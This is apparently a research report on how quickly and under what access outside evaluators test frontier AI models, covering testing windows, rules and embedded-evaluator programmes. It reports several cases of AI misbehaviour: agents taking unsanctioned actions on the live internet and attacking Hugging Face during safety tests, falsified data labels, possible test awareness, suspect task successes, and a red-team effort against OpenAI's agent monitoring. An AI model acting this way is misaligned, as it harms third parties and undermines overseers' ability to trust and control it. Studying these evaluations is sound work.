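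METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. On launch day, the public therefore had an outside expert's judgement about Sol but no reliable outside measurement. METR focused on capability rather than alignment (whether a model's aims match what people want from it) because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models.

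METR's same-day summary for Claude Opus 5.5 also left readers without a usable time horizon.

### The first two weeks

Government institutes seem to need about a week for a first report on a model that interests them.

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro seven days after the release. It ran the model on rented cloud hardware and tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that a set-up error wasn't lowering the model's results.

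CAISI produced these automated scores in a hurry, but they substantially changed the estimate of V4 Pro's capability. DeepSeek's figures implied that it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's implied that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. I would put more weight on CAISI's figure, because CAISI says it committed to its overall suite before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on two of the nine benchmarks. However, CAISI is an American government agency and may have an interest in showing that Chinese models are behind. Its report covers only capability, with no results on whether V4 Pro refuses harmful requests or on biological weapons.

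The joint report on Kimi K3 also took seven days. It came out four days before the model's weights, which were released on 27 July according to Anzen Research, a small group that audits models. The timing was good because open weights can't be withdrawn once they are released. UK AISI and CAISI tested only cyberattack skills, and only some of those, because of the way the model was hosted. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

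The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so this result does not show that K3 could break into a well-run company.

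Anzen Research notes that when K3's weights came out, the model had this assessment of its capabilities but no outside audit of its intentions. Anzen carried out its own audit. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds more cyber tests, on a copy of the model that the company ran itself. Neither report has a clear date.

AISI published its report on Claude Mythos Preview within 13 days of Anthropic announcing the model. It found continued improvement in capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Most other evaluators could not check these results because access to the model was restricted.

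OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI published its report on the model's cyber skills on 30 April, again after seven days, according to Digital Today. The two institutes' first reports on five models (GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Astra) had a median delay of seven days. The median covers only models that the institutes chose to write about.

There is less evidence for benchmark organisations. On 1 May, eight days after GPT-5.5's release, ARC Prize published an analysis of how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played, though the scores themselves may have been available sooner. Together with Astra's same-day score, this suggests that first results take from zero days to about a week, but two cases are very little evidence.

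### Longer waits

Later results tend to be by-products of other work, or comparisons across many models. AISI's evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol came from a test that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Willison quoted the accompanying technical paper on 5 August. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges and found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. As far as AISI knows, these actions did no real harm.

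*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) named two of the seven models tested, Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in connection with rogue actions. The most serious case involved Mythos 5. The incident revealed something about Sol's conduct, but AISI had not designed the test to measure that, and by 25 November its list had no post devoted to Sol.

The episode probably influenced the evaluation of Astra. According to OpenAI, AISI based that test on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. If AISI's own incident was one of them, AISI had results from a new test little more than five weeks after it happened.

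AISI's comparison of open and closed models appeared 74 to 88 days after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release. It found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 had roughly the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI had reported a larger gap of eight months, but it measured overall capability. Someone interested mainly in cyberattacks therefore had good reason to wait for AISI's result.

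METR took 31 days to add Mythos Preview to its time horizon page. At the same time, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the extra weeks did not produce a precise figure.

The gaps in the table are harder to interpret. METR had listed no dedicated report on Astra, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro by 20 November, and AISI had no dedicated post on Claude Opus 5.5 by 25 November, but either body may have tested these models privately.

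### Does the evidence arrive in a set order?

The results that take the least work to produce will probably appear first. Benchmarks can run automatically once built. Tests of agents and cyberattacks need more setup and manual checking. Studies with human participants take longest because researchers have to recruit people and watch them work.

DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the first part of this sequence best, with benchmark scores after a week and a dedicated cyber comparison more than two months later. Astra fits if we count only what evaluators published themselves, because ARC Prize's score came 25 days before AISI's post. If we also count the summaries in the system card, Astra's benchmark scores and agent tests appeared at the same time.

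The other cases fit this pattern less well. METR's agent tests of Sol were public while OpenAI was still limiting access to chosen partners, and the first result listed for Mythos Preview is a cyber evaluation. For Kimi K3, the benchmark and the simulated network attack appeared in the same report. The two categories also overlap, since the browser benchmark in that report is an automatically scored cyber test.

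The order in which results appear probably depends on when each evaluator gets access to the model. If everyone has to wait for the release, the quick tests finish first. But if the developer gives one evaluator access a few weeks early, a slow test can be ready on launch day, before anyone else has run a quick one.

None of the outside work on these six models covered the last stage, measuring how well people perform with a model's help. AISI had listed no such study by 25 November, and METR had listed none by 20 November. AISI does run studies with human participants, including large persuasion experiments published in December 2025 and a pilot study of workplace tasks from February 2026. But it presents them as answers to general questions, not as reports on a new release.

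Some launch-day results do use data from people, but the evaluators collected it in advance. Before launching its benchmark, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions they needed. It could then report on Astra's launch day that the model, with the harness built around OpenAI's features, needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize can use the same baseline for the next model. But those people played without AI, so the comparison can't show how much Astra would add to a person's abilities. More than seven months after the release of Mythos Preview, estimates of how much any of these models would help an inexperienced attacker still had to rely mainly on tests of the models working alone.

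## How long do outside evaluators get before a release, and what do the rules require?

Outside evaluators who get a new frontier model before release usually have it for three days to three weeks, judging by published access windows. Two widely cited norms call for at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for a proper evaluation. Both norms allow exceptions, and the laws and pledges on outside evaluation mostly cover disclosure or access rather than how long a test should last.

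### The documented windows

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collected the published testing windows and quoted the system card or evaluator's report behind each one. An AI model did much of the research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, but advises readers to look at the originals. The table uses these figures for every row except the last two, which come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5. The last column counts weekdays and ignores public holidays.

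| Model | Release | Evaluator | Stated window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | most work done in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 10–15 |
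| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | access from 10 July, three weeks of work | 15–20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | less than a week, from 22 September | at most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | one week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
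| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | one week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | at most 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

The median window is five weekdays.

Two of the rows have a range because the sources describe different things. For o3, OpenAI wrote in its system card that METR's work took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". The figures would agree if OpenAI counted working days. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July, four weeks before the release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August after three weeks of work. It had 20 weekdays if it kept its access until the day before the release, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

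This is not a representative sample. miclchen included only models with a specific or approximate duration, and many others had outside testers whose time nobody disclosed. Every row in the table is about OpenAI or Anthropic. The only Google entry in miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested in early 2024 for "a number of weeks". It is unclear whether the missing cases would raise or lower the median, because evaluators who felt rushed have good reason to mention it as a caveat and developers who allowed plenty of time have good reason to advertise it.

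The table also leaves out some longer efforts that don't fit the definition of an access window. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) worked on snapshots of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch. These periods cover whole campaigns, and an individual tester may have had access for only a small part of that time. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it isn't much of an outsider.

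Even an accurately reported access window is longer than the time available for testing, because the evaluator also has to connect the model to its own software, find out why some runs fail, and write up the results before the developer's deadline. For example, CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so the rest may have been spent on other tests or preparation. Access that starts seven days before a launch may also end before the launch.

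The developer also needs time to respond to what the evaluator finds. METR finished its tests of o1-preview three days before the release and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before the release. Three days is enough to add a paragraph to a system card or postpone the launch, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

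### When Apollo declined to give a verdict

Apollo Research, which tests whether models pursue hidden aims, had too little time to answer that question for Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

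Apollo gave no formal assessment. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, this was because Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments "would have taken a significant amount of time".

Tests for hidden aims are unusually hard to speed up. A capability test can often reuse tasks from the previous model, but a test for deception stops working if the model recognises it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo had raised this problem about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in the tests, which could mean that it was honest or that it knew it was being tested. Running the same test more times can't show which explanation is right, so the evaluator has to build a new test.

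Apollo's decision was sensible. It could have run its existing tests and reported a low rate of bad behaviour, but many readers would then have concluded that the model was safe. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 anyway, with its own alignment assessment in the system card and no verdict from Apollo. A coverage table would show a blank cell for Apollo and Opus 4.6, just as it would if Apollo had never had access to the model, so readers can't assume that a blank cell means the evaluator lacked interest or permission.

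### Have the windows become shorter?

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer also capped the number of queries, so they ran out before they could run a large evaluation.

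Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thought that outside evaluators got short windows and limited access because they relied on companies to voluntarily let them test private models. As a result, he said, "you have to stay on their good side".

The documented windows only partly support these accounts. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, but METR's windows haven't steadily shrunk. They grew from one week for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to about two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Anthropic's models, they grew from roughly a week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to ten business days for Opus 5.5. Short windows also aren't new, since METR had only five weekdays with o1-preview in 2024.

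The testers may well be right about their own experience, and METR, the best-known evaluator, may well get better terms than most. Axios didn't name the testers who said their time had shrunk or list the models involved, so their accounts can't be compared with the table.

### The norm of 20 business days

The figure of 20 business days appears in two documents from 2025, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1. The Code is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

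An appendix to the Code describes 20 business days or more as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". ("Systemic risks" are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons.) Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code "requires" this period, which is stronger than the text. A company could reasonably argue that a quick automated benchmark is one of the methods that need less time.

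AEF-1 states that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation, but only "when assessing substantially novel systems". A small update to an existing model would not normally count as substantially novel. The standard doesn't specify how big the change has to be, so a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about, say, the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

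Only the GPT-5 window might have reached 20 business days, and the median window in the table was five. Several of the windows predate both documents, and some of the tests may have been of a kind that needs less time, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke a commitment. But AISI and Apollo were testing some of the most capable models for some of the most serious risks, and if 20 business days is appropriate in most cases, it is hard to see why three days would be appropriate for these tests.

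### Why evaluators want longer, and what developers reply

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest case for longer windows. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can find obvious weaknesses using existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but usually can't design a new test, build software for the particular model or repeat a run that went wrong. The main danger is a false negative, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. More time also reduces false positives, because the evaluator can check whether an alarming result holds up.

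Repetition matters most for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs reveal nothing is

$(1 - p)^n$

Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one of Apollo's tests. At that rate, an evaluator with time for 100 runs would see no falsification 84% of the time, and one with time for 500 runs would see none 43% of the time. Apollo completed its 10,000 runs in the three days it had the model. A prepared test can therefore reach a large sample quickly if the developer allows enough queries. Three days is too short for much work on new tests, which was also missing for Opus 4.6.

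Developers have three main objections, which Charnock and colleagues also set out. A long evaluation can delay a launch, and it takes up the time of staff who have to supervise the outsiders. The model may also change so much during those 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version customers get.

A delay of twenty business days is 28 calendar days, nearly half of the sixty days between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A company that waited this long after finishing each model would fall well behind a competitor that didn't. It would fall behind much less if outsiders could work alongside its own testers in the last month of development, provided the model was ready enough to be worth testing.

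Checkpoints can change before release, which is a good reason for a final check but not for a short evaluation window. Evaluators can build and debug their tests on an early version and run them again on a later one, as SecureBio did with two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. This works less well when the developer changes something fundamental at the end, such as the safeguards, because the early results may then be of little use. For the most part, only the developers know how often this happens.

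Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, the numbers that show how likely the model was to choose each possible word. With these, an evaluator can estimate how often a model would give a certain answer without asking it thousands of times. They propose three levels of access and suggest matching them to the size of the advance:

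- A minor update might need only black-box access and basic information about the model.
- For a significant jump in capability, evaluators would also get a partial view of the model's internals, the ability to train it further on their own data, and more documentation.
- For a step-change, they would get full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

By the same logic, evaluators could get a few days for an update and a month or more for a very different model. But nobody knows for certain which kind a release is until someone has tested it.

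Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks public release is no longer the important barrier because "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already", Axios reported. The July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a safety test, is strong evidence that he is right. If he is, even a four-week window before launch starts too late to prevent such harm. It would still be useful for risks that depend on public access, such as a customer who wants help making a weapon.

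### What the laws and pledges require

The EU Code has the most detailed rules on outside evaluation, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Other companies must find another way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models, which have applied since August 2025.

A signatory to the Code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before it goes on the EU market, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions. The company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty. The Code is vague about what counts as "appropriate" conditions for the evaluators. These could be best practice, the state of the art or something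 more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper largely because the Code doesn't explain what each would involve.

After the release, a signatory has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This duty also has an exception for models that are similarly safe or safer. The signatory can't normally delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. This is the closest the Code comes to a publication deadline, but it doesn't require evaluators to finish or publish by any date.

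American state law relies on disclosure. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The report must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in the company's risk assessment, and a company that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. The deadline in these laws applies to the developer's own report, not to any outside test.

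The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has broader aims but less legal force. It is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. A company could do this with one audit a year of its safety controls and never show an outsider a new model before launch. Still, the accord has had some effect. In November, OpenAI presented its programme of outside assessors as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

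Where these rules don't apply, the terms depend on private contracts. Brundage and colleagues found that the public rarely sees these contracts and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work at a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. They could in principle make the pre-release access window much less important, because they wouldn't have to wait for the developer to hand over a nearly finished model.

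Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an embedded evaluator programme in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, but the two companies were still working out the details, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

The right to publish was the most contentious issue. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reported, in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve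 the full text of reports. Three days later, Anthropic had apparently softened its position.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Its six members have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

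Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying it can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

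These terms are a clear improvement on METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the announcement but under an older agreement, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and they call their work relatively lightweight.

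METR had much more information for its next report, which took much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An early warning loses much of its value after sixteen weeks. The 113 days run from the date of the snapshot rather than from a release, so they aren't an evaluation delay as such, but they suggest that evaluations with deep access can still be slow even though they produce better evidence.

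Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. He complains in particular about the loss of the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might slow down AI-driven research. According to the notice on METR's review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR had been investigating for some months, so it may have agreed to those terms earlier.

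OpenAI's programme is more limited so far. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, in training, in tests and in internal use.
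- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards). It also intends to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to independent evaluation.

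Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that limits what Transluce can publish. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material in Transluce's report, although Transluce may reveal whether they affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds something alarming in an unreleased model, the committee will find out, but the public won't hear it from Transluce before the release.

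Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,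 that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's announcement partly supports the critics, since it makes clear that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva. Whoever is right, the dispute could make staff more cautious.

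Neither company's arrangements include a fixed testing period before each release. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are the lengths of the pilots, and OpenAI could launch a new model before, during or after either of them. METR asked developers in October to allow "timely" publication, which is sensible but hard to enforce without a number of days. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, plus extra reviews whenever it releases a new model or has a serious incident. Evaluators would then already know the company's systems when a new release prompted a review.

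## What makes an outside evaluation fast or slow?

METR's time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, even though the model could in theory finish all the tasks in about a day. Work that people have to do takes up most of the remaining time. Waiting for access, building new tests and getting a report approved can add much more time.

### The steps of a time-horizon evaluation

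METR describes the procedure on the page where it posts its measurements:

1. Staff set up access to the model. If the model isn't public yet, they also set up access controls and debug any unfamiliar behaviour in the API.
2. They try the model on a small development set of tasks. At this stage they choose a scaffold (METR's word for a harness) and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
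3. They run the model on a separate, larger test set. It attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs.
4. They restart runs that stopped because the infrastructure broke, and repair tasks that turn out to be faulty.
5. They check whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes) and look for suspect successes. Software and staff both flag runs, and several people then review the flagged ones and settle the scores.
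6. They put the scores through an analysis program. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

More computing power speeds up the third step and the reruns in the fourth. It does little for the other steps, which depend on people noticing that something is wrong and deciding what to do about it. If the runs take one day of a 7- to 14-day evaluation, making them instantaneous would save only that day, or 7–14% of the time, while halving the other work would save three to six and a half days.

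Reviewing a model's successes is slow but worth the time. METR could have published its GPT-5.4 evaluation sooner without this review, but it would have reported a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers disqualified some of the successes, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours, as OpenAI recounts in its advice to evaluators.

The procedure alone can explain a delay like the 15 days for Claude Opus 4.6, but not the 77 days for Gemini 3 Pro or the wait of more than five months for GPT-5.5.

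### Why more capable models take longer

A time-horizon evaluation needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. If the model solves nearly every task, the test is saturated, and evaluators can tell only that the model's limit is above their hardest tasks.

When a model solves a task with probability $p$, the information that one run gives about the position of the fitted curve is proportional to

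$p(1-p)$

This is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one that it solves 98% of the time. An evaluator would need about 13 runs of the easier task to learn as much as from one run of the harder one, so extra computing power is a poor substitute for harder tasks.

The effect was already visible with Claude Opus 4.5. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave the model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Error bars had historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, but the upper end for Opus 4.5 was more than four times the estimate. After Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", as Understanding AI reported.

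Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that most of the original tasks had taken human contractors 8 hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. METR times most tasks by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. One attempt at a 40-hour task takes a full working week, and a failed attempt doesn't count towards the average time. METR can use expert estimates instead, which are quicker to get but probably less reliable.

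Longer tasks also slow down the runs. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. But even at five times human speed, an agent would need 32 hours for a task that takes a person 160 hours, which is longer than the day that METR's whole task set should take.

Larger token budgets make an evaluation slower and more expensive. When AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, according to OpenAI. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens may badly underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

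Newer models also tend to find more ways to score points without doing the task as intended, so reviewers have a larger number of suspect runs to read.

### Money, staff and the choice of models

Some tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, with serious software flaws that nobody had published. He said his company would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 40 would cost $2–4 million. One AI company told him its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would mean letting a model search other people's systems for weaknesses.

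Staff time is harder to increase quickly. METR gives priority to evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI. It also measures some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes a time horizon only when it has an estimate "that we can stand behind". This condition is sensible, but it can leave the most capable models without a published figure because they are hard to measure.

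In 2026, METR's time horizon measurements competed with other work for its staff's time. After logging a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR went more than five months without logging another. METR's list of posts shows that in the meantime it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their general release and reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents. The two organisations also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate about it.

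These choices seem reasonable. The public would have learned little from another time horizon if the model was beyond the range METR could measure reliably, while the investigation produced information that nobody outside OpenAI had. But the choices also meant a longer wait for GPT-5.5's time horizon.

Rules against conflicts of interest could leave evaluators even more short of staff. In October, AI companies and evaluators discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. This would help protect trade secrets. But METR, which has six people inside Anthropic and has also agreed to assess OpenAI, would need a second team with similar skills.

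### Limits on access

Testers told Axios that their connections were shared and capped, which can add days to an evaluation. Suppose an evaluation needs 1,000 runs of 2 million tokens each, and the developer allows 1 million tokens a minute. One evaluator using the whole cap would finish in about 33 hours. Four evaluators sharing it equally would each need about five and a half days, which is longer than a Monday-to-Friday access window even if nothing goes wrong. If each run used 100 million tokens, the whole cap would allow only about 14 runs a day.

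These numbers are invented, because developers rarely publish the caps they set for testers, but they illustrate why a short window and a low cap are worse together. An evaluator with plenty of time can leave a slow test running, and one with plenty of capacity can finish a prepared test in days, as Apollo did with its 10,000 runs on Astra.

Evaluators without an invitation can't start during a restricted release. The public got GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days after the first customers, so an uninvited group that needed one to two weeks would have finished 20 to 27 days after the limited launch. Most outsiders had no date for when they would get access to Claude Mythos Preview.

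Evaluators don't need permission to test open-weight models, but they do need a way to run them. Many are too large for an ordinary computer, so evaluators usually rent hardware or use a company that hosts the model. METR looks for a host that runs the model correctly and reliably. It also requires the host to keep no record of prompts or outputs, because its tasks are private and future models might have seen the answers if the tasks leaked into training data.

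How a model is hosted can also limit the tests, as it did when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3. A smaller group could rent hardware, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it would need the money to do so and staff who can set it up.

### Legal risk for uninvited researchers

Researchers without an agreement can buy access like any other customer, but the terms of use may forbid the tests they want to run. A test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack looks much like an attempt to get help with one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Yong and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' rules against misuse therefore discourage honest safety research. Some researchers fear that the company will suspend their accounts or take legal action if they do the research or publish it.

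Stanford HAI's policy brief on the paper, which examined seven leading developers, says companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Researchers can instead apply to a company's access programme. But AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* says some of these programmes didn't respond, so researchers had to keep waiting or risk losing their accounts. Both sources describe policies from around 2024, and some have probably changed since.

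Researchers with contacts at leading companies face less risk because they can ask someone for permission. A speaker presenting the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* said that less well-connected researchers worried about losing their accounts and hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies. These worries probably reduce the number of evaluations more than they slow each one down, and measurements of delay don't include studies that nobody starts.

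Evaluators hired by a company face a different legal problem. Brundage and colleagues note that these evaluators usually have far less money than the developers they assess. A developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price, and even a weak case could ruin a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators will rationally turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside opinion is most valuable.

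### How one agreement can speed up testing and limit publication

Outside evaluators often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get early access. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the terms of one such arrangement. OpenAI gave METR early access to the model and its raw reasoning, provided a guide to setting up the Codex software for outside assessors, and told METR about incidents inside the company.

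This help let METR publish on the day of the limited launch. The raw reasoning makes suspect runs easier to judge, and the guide probably saved some work on the scaffold. An evaluator with only public access would have had none of this help.

In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. According to METR, both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. It could also publish any parts that relied only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

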